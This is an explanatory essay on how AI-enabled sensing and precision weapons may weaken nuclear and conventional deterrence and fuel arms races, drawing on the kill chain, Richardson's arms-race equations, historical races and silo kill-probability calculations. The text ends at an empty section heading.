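# How AI-Enabled Sensing and Precision Weapons Could Drive Arms Races and Weaken Deterrence

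## How could better sensors and more accurate weapons weaken deterrence?

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discussed two ways this can happen: an attacker may hold back because it expects heavy losses or failure in the attack itself, or because it fears the punishment that would follow. Between nuclear-armed states, the threat of punishment matters most, and it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a first attack and still inflict unacceptable damage.

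A counterforce attack targets an enemy's weapons and command system rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the enemy unable to retaliate in any serious way. Such a strike has long looked close to impossible, and Daryl Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, gives three physical reasons. Nuclear weapons are small, so they are easy to hide. Each is so destructive that an attacker must find and destroy nearly all of them. Missiles mostly get through defences, so any that survive the strike will probably reach their targets. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, from AI Frontiers, points out that the attacker must also destroy submarines and truck-mounted missiles at the same moment, while preventing launch on warning (firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands).

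In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press describe three ways to raise a force's survivability, meaning the share of it that military planners expect to remain usable after an attack. Hardening puts weapons in reinforced silos and bunkers. Hiding moves them around on land or under the sea. Redundancy gives the attacker more weapons to destroy than it can manage. Lieber and Press argue that all three have weakened because accurate missiles threaten the silos, better sensors threaten hidden weapons, and cuts in arsenals since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to hit.

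Survivability matters for two kinds of stability. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels driven to build more weapons because the other has built them. A state can improve one at the expense of the other. If it doubles its stock of well-hidden missiles, a surprise attack on it becomes pointless, which improves crisis stability, but its rival has a reason to build more too.

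### The kill chain

Destroying a hidden weapon takes a sequence of steps that soldiers call the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The wording grew out of a 1996 forecast by General Ronald Fogleman, then the service's chief of staff. He said that in the first quarter of the twenty-first century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moves on the surface of the Earth, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). Analysts still disagree about whether his forecast has come true for nuclear weapons.

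A mobile launcher is a truck that carries, raises and fires a missile. It normally sits in a garage on a base, but in a crisis its crew drives it into the countryside to hide it.

To find it, the other side has to notice something worth a closer look, such as a long vehicle on the access road in a satellite image. There are far too many images for people to inspect. According to *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, by the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the agency detects and identifies objects automatically using computer vision from Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that began in 2017. NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, said in 2025 that AI was helping the agency sift millions of detections a day, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025).

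AI can also learn the truck's routine before any crisis begins. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, compares this to the phone apps that drivers use to get a discount on car insurance. The insurer combines location, speed, braking and turns into a pattern that shows whether a parent or a teenager is driving. An intelligence agency could build a similar profile of a missile unit from its fuel deliveries, guard changes, radio traffic and usual roads.

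Fixing the truck means confirming what it is and locating it precisely enough to hit. From above, a launcher may look like a timber lorry or a decoy. AI combines signals such as a radar return, an intercepted radio call and a heat reading, which may together point to one vehicle even though each proves little alone.

Tracking means continuing to follow a target after locating it. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 13 kilometres during a weapon's 20-minute flight, so an old position is nearly useless. Software can steer a drone to keep the truck in view, or propose which satellite should observe it next. If the truck disappears into a tunnel and the track breaks, Air Force doctrine calls for operators to return to fixing its position, and possibly to finding it again.

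In the target step, staff choose a weapon, check the legal and military restrictions and obtain approval to fire. According to the doctrine, this step can take longer than any other. Software can shorten it by matching weapons to targets. The Russian business outlet BFM.ru reported in *Украина стала одним из полигонов для обкатки системы Maven* (2026) that Maven rates the threat an object poses and determines which weapons could hit it.

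Engaging is the attack itself, during which AI may steer a drone on its final approach. Assessing means checking the result. Image software can compare pictures from before and after the strike and flag a truck that looks intact, so commanders can order a second shot.

Faster software could shorten the time between spotting a target and sending an aircraft to strike it. Benitez (2017), in *It's About Time*, describes an airstrike from before the AI era, in which someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in Baghdad at about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003. Commanders re-routed a bomber at 2:48, and it had struck by 3 p.m., so roughly four-fifths of the hour passed before the aircraft turned towards the target. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Whitworth told a 2025 conference that Maven had cut one unit's time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise.

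The Baghdad strike also shows the limit of speed, because US forces captured Hussein alive that December. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits the Maven Smart System, the programme's main software platform, with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is about 340 a day, but the total doesn't show how many of the targets were moving or trying to hide, or how many the operators had identified correctly. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's AI made targeting more accurate.

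People often use "AI" to mean two things. One is an autonomous platform, such as a drone or an uncrewed submarine, that carries a sensor to a place where nobody could keep one before. The other is software that analyzes sensor data, including data from satellites that have been in orbit for years. Press lists them as separate trends, and they have different weaknesses. A defender can shoot down a drone or keep it out of range, but needs decoys, false signals or other deception to counter the software. New software can spread quickly across every sensor a military already owns, but it can't find a truck that left no trace in the data.

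### The central argument

The case that these technologies endanger deterrence runs through four premises, each open to a different kind of test.

1. Forces become findable. The best confirmation would be proof that one state had followed another's launchers or submarines continuously for weeks. Repeated failure by well-equipped searchers would count against it, as when the US-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. Secrecy is the main obstacle to any test. The United States at times trailed every deployed Soviet ballistic missile submarine, and outside experts went on calling those submarines invulnerable. Press thinks that only a few offices in the Pentagon can measure today's balance, and that Russia and China are probably unsure of it themselves. Everyone else has to reason from technical models and from wars against non-nuclear opponents.

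2. Found forces can be destroyed. Missile tests, calculations of how much blast a silo can withstand, and the record of wartime strikes all bear on this. The premise fails if weapons arrive after the truck has moved on, or if the attacker can destroy launchers only a few at a time. A campaign that needs a week gives the victim a week to respond, so success against single trucks does not establish that a disarming strike would work.

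3. Each side fears this. The evidence is in military writings, planning documents and spending on protection. Chris Buckley of *The New York Times* reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found military researchers worried that American AI would help US forces detect, track and strike China's missiles, as Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, relates. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could cut its decision time from between 15 and 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Such papers are good evidence of what specialists think. They are weaker evidence about China's leaders, and specialists everywhere have reasons to stress the threats they study.

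4. Fear leads to building, to quicker launch postures and to pressure to strike first. These are three separate outcomes, and a state could show one without the others. For building, the timing and the stated reasons matter. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, which fits the premise, but Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that the size of the force has followed leaders' judgments about who the main adversary is. For launch postures, the signs would be changes in doctrine, alert levels or the authority of field commanders to fire. Pressure to strike first is the hardest to observe, since it would appear only in a grave crisis and mostly in private. Evidence that frightened states respond mainly with better hiding and more diverse forces would count against the premise.

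The first two premises concern what machines can do, but the last two concern what people believe and then choose, so fear can weaken deterrence even where the sensors fall short. Some scholars expect AI to help those hiding nuclear forces as much as those searching for them, but Press notes that even sceptics concede that the operators of these forces will be less confident that their forces can survive an attack. A government may then build up its forces to protect itself while its rival thinks it is preparing to attack, a pattern that scholars call the security dilemma.

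The link between fear and arms racing is less clear. In the 2017 Belfer Center brief, Lieber and Press called arms racing "nearly inevitable". By 2023, Press argued that a state could still build a robust deterrent without launch on warning or a major expansion if it carefully mixed different kinds of weapons. The technology can also calm a crisis. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which introduces a set of essays by security scholars, is pessimistic overall but says that AI could help leaders distinguish real signals from noise and that satellites could give them more time to decide.

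### How certain must retaliation be?

If sensors and weapons improve a great deal, whether deterrence fails depends on how likely retaliation has to be to deter an attack, which has long been disputed.

Press counts among the "optimists" McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, and the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Richard Ned Lebow. They hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because hardly any rational leader would accept a small chance of losing cities. Press also quotes Avery Goldstein, who wrote that a nuclear-armed state need not convince an aggressor that retaliation is "certain, or even likely, only that it is possible". A rough calculation shows the appeal of this view. An attacker who would gain G and lose L with probability p should hold back whenever p × L exceeds G. If the loss is a thousand times the gain, any chance of retaliation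 above one in a thousand is enough to deter the attack.

Pessimists answer that deterrence has to work even in the worst circumstances, against an enemy who is enraged, desperate or already losing a war. To such a leader, the gain from disarming the other side may look enormous, and one chance in a thousand may seem worth taking. Pessimists therefore want retaliation to be assured. They also want it to be large, whereas optimists think threatening a couple of cities is enough.

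Optimists and pessimists about deterrence can draw different conclusions from the same numbers. In a simple example, an attacker must complete five steps, from finding to engaging, against each of 20 mobile launchers. If every step independently succeeds 90 percent of the time, each launcher has a 59 percent chance of being hit, and about eight survive on average. If the success rate rises to 99 percent, the expected number of survivors falls to one, but the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying all 20. An optimist would argue that no sane leader would accept the remaining 63 percent risk of nuclear retaliation. A pessimist would point out that the expected surviving force has shrunk from eight missiles to one, which missile defences might then intercept. Real failures would also not be independent, because a good decoy design might save most of the launchers at once, while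 a stolen list of hiding places might lead to the loss of them all.

Governments have mostly sided with the pessimists when planning their own forces. According to Press, the United States and Russia always have, and Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea seem to agree. China was the exception for years, describing its vulnerable arsenal as sufficient, until it too began to build a force that would certainly be able to retaliate. The optimists could still be right about what deters, since a government may seek more safety than it needs. But even if they are right and a disarming strike remains very unlikely, states that insist on assured retaliation will still build more weapons and keep them on higher alert when they feel exposed.

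### Conventional forces

Better sensors and more accurate weapons could also weaken conventional deterrence. It relies more than nuclear deterrence on convincing an attacker that the attack would fail, and the forces used for this often depend on movement to survive. Bracken lists aircraft carriers, aeroplanes, satellites and leadership groups, as well as missiles and submarines, among the targets that AI could help to track. If an enemy could find and sink a fleet in the first hours of a war, the fleet would do less to deter an attack, and its commanders would have more reason to fire early.

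An attacker might also use non-nuclear missiles against nuclear forces, believing that the victim would hesitate to respond with nuclear weapons. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats this possibility as a new danger. However, accurate conventional weapons also give leaders a way to respond in a crisis without using nuclear weapons. Restraint is hard to arrange because modern conventional power, like counterforce, depends on surveillance and precision strike. Lieber and Press expect the United States to keep improving both, whether or not it intends to threaten anyone's nuclear arsenal.

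## Why do states race in arms, and what did past races lead to?

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of the security dilemma. No world authority can guarantee a state's safety, so each state has to protect itself, and many of the ways it can do so make other states less safe. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but the navy that kept Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring Britain "any nearer to Berlin". Jervis thinks the British were right that Germany intended its fleet as a weapon against them, but that they overlooked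 how exposed German colonies and trade already were to the British navy.

The dilemma is most severe for a state that would lose a great deal by holding back while its rival armed or attacked. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere early in its neighbours' politics. A state that can survive a surprise attack is in a position similar to Britain's, and doesn't have to match every weapon its rival buys or act on the first ambiguous sign of danger. Well-hidden nuclear forces give a government that freedom, which it loses if its rival's sensors can find them.

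### Offence, defence and where sensors fit

Jervis defines attackers as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This advantage affects arms races by changing how much a state must spend to offset its rival's forces. Suppose each state can offset a dollar of the other's spending on attacking forces with 50 cents. If one spends an extra $100 million, its rival responds with $50 million, the first state responds with $25 million, and the increases keep shrinking. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.20, each increase is larger than the one before.

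The balance also affects crises because it determines whether a state does better by striking first or waiting. Before 1914, most European leaders believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilization and win quickly. They had already acted on this belief when trenches and machine guns proved it wrong.

It also matters whether observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. If some weapons only protect, a state can buy them without threatening anyone, and a state that buys other kinds gives its neighbours some warning. Few weapons are that clear. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds:

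| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Arms races are likely and crises turn into wars. Europe before 1914 came close to this. | States alarm each other, but all can be fairly secure. Most of history resembles this. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning of an attack. | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away. |

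Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". Neither superpower could protect its cities, so each was safe only because it could retaliate. Missiles aimed at cities therefore helped preserve the peace, while city defences and warheads accurate enough to destroy the rival's missiles threatened it. Jervis thought that survivable forces had given the superpowers the equivalent of a defensive advantage, since each could cancel out the other's spending on a disarming strike by spending much less on protecting its own forces. The argument that hidden forces are becoming findable implies that this cost ratio is shifting towards the attacker. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, also treat the effect of AI competition on the risk of great-power war as depending partly on whether the technology favours offence or defence.

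Sensors are hard to classify in this scheme. Jervis classed warning systems and hardened silos as purely defensive because they do not make a first strike easier. That is roughly true of a satellite that detects the heat of a missile launch, which reveals little about trucks that have not fired. But if a state uses a radar satellite to watch garages and roads for missile trucks leaving their bases, which could be an early sign of attack, the same images also show it where to aim. AI software makes classification harder still, because a rival can count satellites but cannot see whether the program reading their images raises an alarm or passes coordinates to a missile crew.

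Jervis came closest to this problem when he discussed equipment for hunting submarines. A peaceful state could reassure its rival by giving up that equipment, but it would still need antisubmarine research to learn whether its own submarines were safe, and it might need the ships and aircraft to protect merchant convoys. It would also tend to assume that its rival felt no alarm, because it knew its own intentions were harmless. These obstacles apply equally to sensors used to find trucks.

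Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, is more pessimistic about reassurance. When defence has a clear advantage, every state has a reason to buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little about a state's motives. In Montgomery's view, states can show that they are peaceful without endangering themselves only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. Offence and defence are not distinguishable when the same satellite is used for both warning and targeting.

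### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, expressed the action and reaction of an arms race in two equations. If x and y are the arms levels of two rivals, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two levels change. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* explains that k and l measure mutual fear, or how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms. The constants a and b measure "fatigue", the economic burden that slows further increases. The terms g and h represent grievances, which can lead a state to arm even against an unarmed rival.

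The race settles down if the damping outweighs the reactions, which in mathematical terms means that a × b is greater than k × l. When both sides have the same values, each levels off where its rate of change is zero, at g/(a − k). With a = 0.5 and g = 1 on both sides, a reaction of k = 0.4 gives a final level of 1/0.1, or 10. Raising k to 0.45 gives 1/0.05, or 20. At k = 0.6 the reactions outweigh the damping and arms grow without limit. If both sides start with nothing and one unit of time is a year, the three races go as follows:

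| Reaction (k) | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 7.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 17.2 | 63.9 | 536 | No limit |

A small rise in k, from 0.4 to 0.45, doubles the final level, but the difference is hard to spot in the first decade. Better sensors could raise k, because a state has a stronger reason to build in response to each rival missile if those missiles can find and hit more of its launchers. Submarines can have the opposite effect. Jervis pointed out that one side's submarine-launched missiles are not the main threat to the other side's submarines, so each government can build as many as it likes without forcing the other to respond.

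The model leaves out states' limited budgets and their options to find allies, sign treaties or go to war. It also treats a fortress and a bomber as the same. It assumes that each side knows the other's strength and responds to what its rival has today, although governments usually plan for what a rival may have in ten years. Still, Jervis thought Richardson's theory fitted Europe before 1914 well, because defence budgets then reacted sharply to increases on the other side.

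### The Anglo-German battleship race

In *Arms Races*, Huntington (1958) defines an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in weapons by two states or coalitions with conflicting aims or mutual fears. It can be quantitative, with each side adding more of the weapons it already has, or qualitative, with each side replacing them with better ones. The naval race between Britain and Germany from 1898 to 1912 was both.

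Germany began its naval race with Britain without aiming to match the British fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted a fleet large enough that Britain could not fight it without losing so many ships that France and Russia could then overpower the Royal Navy. The plan backfired because the growing German fleet pushed Britain towards France and Russia. Tirpitz also expected a "danger zone", a period in which Britain might destroy his fleet before it was strong enough to defend itself. Some senior British figures talked of such an attack, and Germany periodically feared one, but according to Huntington the British government never seriously considered it.

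States also armed to intimidate their rivals, not only because they feared them. Military Strategy Magazine counts bigger armaments programmes as part of the "armed diplomacy" that states used before 1914, along with mobilizations and exercises near a rival's borders. Tirpitz's fleet fits that description at least as well as it fits the security dilemma, in which both sides mainly want to be safe.

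In 1904 the British admiral John Fisher proposed a battleship armed entirely with heavy guns. The first, HMS *Dreadnought*, entered service in 1906 and made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Britain had 63 of the older battleships to Germany's 26, a lead of about 2.4 to 1. By 1908 Britain had authorized 12 Dreadnoughts and Germany nine, a lead of only 1.3 to 1. Many in Britain thought Fisher had thrown away the country's advantage. Many Germans were delighted, although Germany now had to widen the Kiel Canal for the bigger ships.

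Huntington defends Fisher. The United States had authorized two similar ships in March 1905, and Germany was moving in the same direction, so the older fleet was going to lose its value anyway. Britain's traditional policy of letting others innovate and then outbuilding them had also allowed France to match or lead it in ironclad warships from 1860 to 1865. A country with a lead in AI-enabled sensing would have even less reason to wait than Fisher did, because the weapons that lost their value would mostly belong to its rival.

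In 1909 the British government ordered four extra Dreadnoughts because it wrongly suspected that Germany was secretly building faster than it had announced. German strength in the new ships peaked in 1911 at 64 percent of Britain's, and in 1912 Tirpitz accepted a ratio of 16 to 10 in Britain's favour. Relations were improving when war came in 1914, so the naval race did not lead to it directly. The race probably had a larger effect on alliances, since it had helped to put Britain on the side of France and Russia.

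### The missile gap

Bad information can drive a race, as it did with the four extra Dreadnoughts, and Richardson's equations give a sense of how much it can matter. If each side always believes that the other has 50% more arms than it really does, both behave as if k were 0.6 instead of 0.4, and a race that should have levelled off at 10 never levels off.

US intelligence agencies made a famous overestimate of this kind during the Cold War. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, they forecast that it could have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960 and, as president, sped up work on the land-based Minuteman missile and the submarine-launched Polaris. But in September 1961, helped by photographs from the new Corona spy satellites, US analysts put the Soviet force at only 10 to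 25 launchers, and even that was probably too high. Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, describes the Soviet force of 1962 as small and "woefully inadequate" in survivability.

Better sensing might well have calmed the race on the American side. Corona returned its first film in August 1960, and the missile gap scare was over little more than a year later. If the satellites had flown in 1957, Kennedy would have had a weaker case for building so fast. But the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a number it settled on well after learning that the gap did not exist.

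Even with better information, officials can misjudge an opponent's strength. In 1914 German officials estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while French officials estimated that the German army had 134,000 more men than theirs. The two countries agreed about the size of everyone else's forces, which suggests that the problem was bias more than a lack of information. Huntington argues that armed services inevitably overstate an opponent's strength, and cites 1956, when exaggerated reports of Soviet aircraft production helped persuade Congress to give the Air Force an extra $900 million. Politicians can also underestimate an opponent. In the 1930s the British government under Stanley Baldwin was reluctant to believe reports of German air rearmament, and Britain rearmed late.

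Better American sensing worsened the Soviet Union's position. The satellite photographs that reassured Washington also showed where the Soviet launchers were, and in October 1961 a senior US official announced that the United States was far ahead. Soviet leaders now knew that their rival could see how weak they were. They sent missiles to Cuba the following year, and Long notes that by the end of the decade they had reached rough parity in numbers, with much better survivability. The satellites weren't the only reason for this build-up, since Soviet leaders already knew that they were behind. But the episode suggests that good sensing alarms a state that has been concealing its weakness, while calming a rival that has been overestimating its strength.

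Huntington treats information as a precondition for an arms race, since a government can match its rival's forces only if it knows roughly what they are. Before the nineteenth century, slow communications often left governments with little idea of each other's military programmes.

### Missile defences and multiple warheads

In the mid-1960s US intelligence watched the Soviet Union build a missile defence around Moscow. The Moscow system eventually had 64 interceptors, far too few to stop a large American attack, but US planners worried about what might come next. They suspected that another set of sites, which they called the Tallinn system, was the start of a nationwide missile defence. The Tallinn sites turned out to be a defence against aircraft, but new missiles take years to develop, so the planners had to decide how to respond before they knew that.

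American planners responded by putting several warheads on each missile and aiming them at different targets, a design known as MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle). The additional warheads would exhaust the interceptors. In 1967 the United States also announced a missile defence of its own, which gave Soviet planners the same problem. The first MIRVed Minuteman missiles, with three warheads each, entered service in 1970, followed in 1971 by the submarine-launched Poseidon, with about ten. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s, some on much larger missiles. The United States kept about 1,700 long-range missiles throughout the decade, but the number of separate targets they could hit rose from about 1,700 to roughly 7,000.

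By then a 1972 treaty had tightly limited missile defences on both sides, which largely removed the original reason for MIRVs, but the programmes continued. Fear of Soviet defences had never been the only reason for them, since planners also valued MIRVs as a cheap way to cover more targets.

Huntington would call this a "complementary" race, in which the two sides build different weapons to fight each other, as when one builds submarines and the other builds submarine hunters. Such races are harder to measure than a contest in battleships. Counting interceptors and warheads does not show which would win, so each side has to judge how well one type of weapon would work against the other, and a cautious planner will assume the worst. A contest between AI-enabled sensors and hidden missile launchers is also complementary, so it is hard to measure for the same reason.

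MIRVs made crises more dangerous even when the two sides had equal forces. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and destroying one silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fired all 100 missiles would destroy only 50 silos. With three warheads per missile, it could destroy all 100 silos with 67 missiles and have 33 left. Jervis warned that if both superpowers came to rely on MIRVed land-based missiles, the most dangerous of his four worlds could return.

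The United States helped create this threat to its own silos by introducing MIRVs in 1970, which the Soviet Union then copied. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, the editors remarked that a government following Britain's old naval policy would not have introduced MIRVs, because it would have expected the Soviet Union to copy them and put America's land-based missiles at risk.

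### Do arms races lead to war?

British Foreign Secretary Edward Grey declared in 1914 that the arms race had made war "inevitable", as History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts. The peacemakers of 1919 agreed and made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations, but the events of the 1930s seemed to prove him wrong. Political scientists have since tried to determine statistically whether arms races cause wars.

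Michael Wallace published the best-known study of arms races and war in 1979, covering 99 serious disputes between major powers. He smoothed each country's military spending over time, then multiplied the two sides' growth rates before the dispute to get an arms race index. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race (82 percent) and three of the other 71 (4 percent).

Paul Diehl tried to replicate this in 1983 with disputes from 1816 to 1970, changing how cases were coded and how the index was built. In his data, only 25 percent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and almost 77 percent of the wars had come without one. The second figure is possible even if arms races make war more likely, because most disputes may not follow an arms race. For example, if ten of 100 disputes follow an arms race, and two of those ten lead to war along with nine of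 the other 90, then 82 percent of the wars happened without an arms race, even though racing doubled the risk.

Two technical choices could explain much of the disagreement. The first is multiplying the two sides' growth rates, which can give a one-sided build-up a high score. Growth of 40 percent on one side and 5 percent on the other yields about the same product as 14 percent on each. The second is recording every pair of opponents separately, which counts the same war several times and gives the world wars heavy weight in the results.

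In 1997 Susan Sample tried to resolve the debate in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, using arms race measures from Wallace's critics. The link between arming and escalation to war was positive and statistically significant for every measure and set of disputes she used. It also held when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. A University of Rochester thesis, *Arms races and the international system*, found a weaker relationship, in which arms races slightly raised the likelihood of war but were neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

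A correlation of either size could still mislead. The danger of war may cause the arms race, since a government that expects a war will arm for it. A territorial quarrel could also cause both the build-up and the war. Wallace concluded that arms races were at the very least an important early warning, and that they might well play a central role in escalation. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to work out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. They called for tests that include other causes of war, follow rivalries over longer periods, rely less on military spending and cover minor powers. Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, extended the tests to minor powers.

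These studies provide little direct evidence about nuclear rivals, because there have been so few and they have avoided full-scale war with one another. The statistics are good evidence that states which arm against each other are more likely to fight, but they can't show how much of that risk would disappear if the states stopped arming.

Huntington thought quantitative arms races were more likely than qualitative ones to end in war. In a quantitative race, he wrote, one side eventually pulls ahead, costs keep rising and governments stir up hostility to justify them, until war may seem preferable to carrying on. In a qualitative race, each new weapon gives the side that is behind a fresh start. He believed that rivals tend to make the same discoveries at about the same time, so qualitative races keep them roughly equal and make war less likely. Such races also cost less than people expect.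 British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, while the navy was introducing the Dreadnought.

He also argued that short races are the most dangerous, and his list of 13 modern ones seems to support this. By the classification in the 1987 reprint, five ended in war after about five years on average, three in agreements after about ten, and four faded away after about 20. The US-Soviet race was still going on. But four of the five wars were parts of the Second World War and the other was the First, so the pattern rests on very few independent cases. War also cuts a race short, which alone would make the races that ended in war look brief.

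AI-enabled sensing belongs to a qualitative race, which by Huntington's reasoning should be safer than a quantitative one, but MIRVs show that this isn't guaranteed. Both superpowers acquired them, and they gave an advantage to whichever side fired first. Similarly, if two states can find each other's launchers, both may be afraid to wait to fire even though their capabilities are equal.

Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself. If it is, then arming is rational, and the underlying cause of any war it provokes is the state's dangerous surroundings. If the state had a better option, the build-up itself is to blame. By this test the Soviet build-up of the 1960s looks reasonable, since the Soviet force was small, vulnerable and visible to its rival. MIRVs are harder to justify, because both sides might have been safer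 if they had agreed not to test them, although American planners did not know at the time how limited Soviet defences would remain. Long objects to treating competition as generally pointless, since the United States gained a large and lasting lead in space and under the sea.

When a state's missile trucks become easier to find, building more of them makes sense if it restores the state's confidence in its deterrent at a lower cost than hiding the trucks better or moving missiles to submarines. If those alternatives would work as well, more trucks mainly give the rival a reason to build more missiles and sensors.

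## How likely is an accurate strike to destroy a whole nuclear force?

The number of weapons a state thinks it needs depends partly on how many it expects to lose in an attack. Analysts can estimate the losses for missiles in silos with a short formula, because silos don't move and are hard to disguise.

### One warhead against one silo

Circular error probable, or CEP, is the distance from the aim point within which half the warheads land. The lethal radius is the greatest distance at which an explosion would still destroy the target. It is larger for more powerful warheads and smaller for harder targets. Engineers express hardness as the blast pressure a structure can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). The chance that one warhead destroys its target is then

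kill probability = reliability × (1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²))

Reliability is the chance that the missile and warhead work, and the part in brackets is the chance that a working warhead lands close enough to destroy its target. Half the working warheads do so if the lethal radius equals the CEP, and 94 percent do if it is twice the CEP. Beyond that, better accuracy adds little, and most of the remaining failures come from missiles that malfunction.

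Press illustrates the effect of accuracy with two warheads from a Minuteman III fired at a Russian silo that can withstand 3,000 psi. In 1985, when the missile had a CEP of 183 metres, the pair had about a 79 percent chance of destroying the silo. Press puts the chance at 96 percent with later guidance and a CEP of about 120 metres.

Press's 79 percent figure is easy to reproduce, but his 96 percent looks slightly too high. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) gives a single Minuteman warhead a 54 percent chance of destroying its target in 1985 and just over 74 percent in 2017. Two shots at 54 percent give 79 percent, but two at 74 percent give only 93 percent. A reliability of 90 percent would produce both of Press's figures, but the 2017 article seems to assume about 80 percent. In a review of the article, *Article Review 88*, Ludvik (2017) notes that roughly a quarter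 of the 1985 warheads would have missed. If 54 percent hit and about 26 percent missed, the other 20 percent must have failed. With that reliability and a lethal radius of about 233 metres, the formula gives 54 percent for 1985 and 74 percent for 2017. The 96 percent figure fits two shots at 80 percent, which is the article's estimate for the W88, the more powerful of the two main warheads on US submarines.

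Uncertainty about the missile's accuracy makes a larger difference. *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) puts the Minuteman's CEP at about 160 metres, not 120. With everything else unchanged, two warheads would then have an 85 percent chance of destroying the silo. An attack with two warheads on each of 100 silos would leave about 15 standing instead of seven.

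Accuracy improved most for submarine-launched missiles. Lieber and Press estimate that a submarine-launched warhead had a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, compared with 80 percent for the W88 in 2017. The Belfer Center brief on the same research gives the modern figure as about 90 percent.

Submarine-launched warheads have improved partly because of a better fuze, the device that triggers the explosion. On the W76, the smaller and more common submarine warhead, the old fuze detonated the warhead at a fixed height, so one that flew slightly too far passed over the silo and exploded beyond it. In 2009 the US Navy began receiving W76s with a fuze that measures the warhead's altitude while it is still 60 to 80 kilometres up. A warhead that is higher than planned will overshoot, so the fuze detonates it sooner, while it is over the silo. Planners also move the aim point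 slightly beyond the silo, so that warheads that would have fallen short pass over it too. Kristensen and colleagues quote an account that describes the first fuze of this kind, designed in the 1980s, as an early use of artificial intelligence in a weapon.

By their calculation, the new fuze raises a W76's chance of destroying a 10,000 psi silo from about 50 percent to 86 percent, almost as good as firing three of the older warheads. Against a 2,000 psi target, the chance is 99 percent. These figures appear to leave out missiles that malfunction. If one in five malfunctions, the chances fall to 69 and 79 percent respectively.

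The US agency that maintains the warheads says the refurbished W76 has no new military capabilities. But the Pentagon described the fuze in budget documents as adding "an efficient hard target kill capability", according to Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017). Kristensen and colleagues estimate that all US submarine warheads could threaten hardened silos by 2017, up from about 20 percent a decade earlier.

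### What else accuracy makes possible

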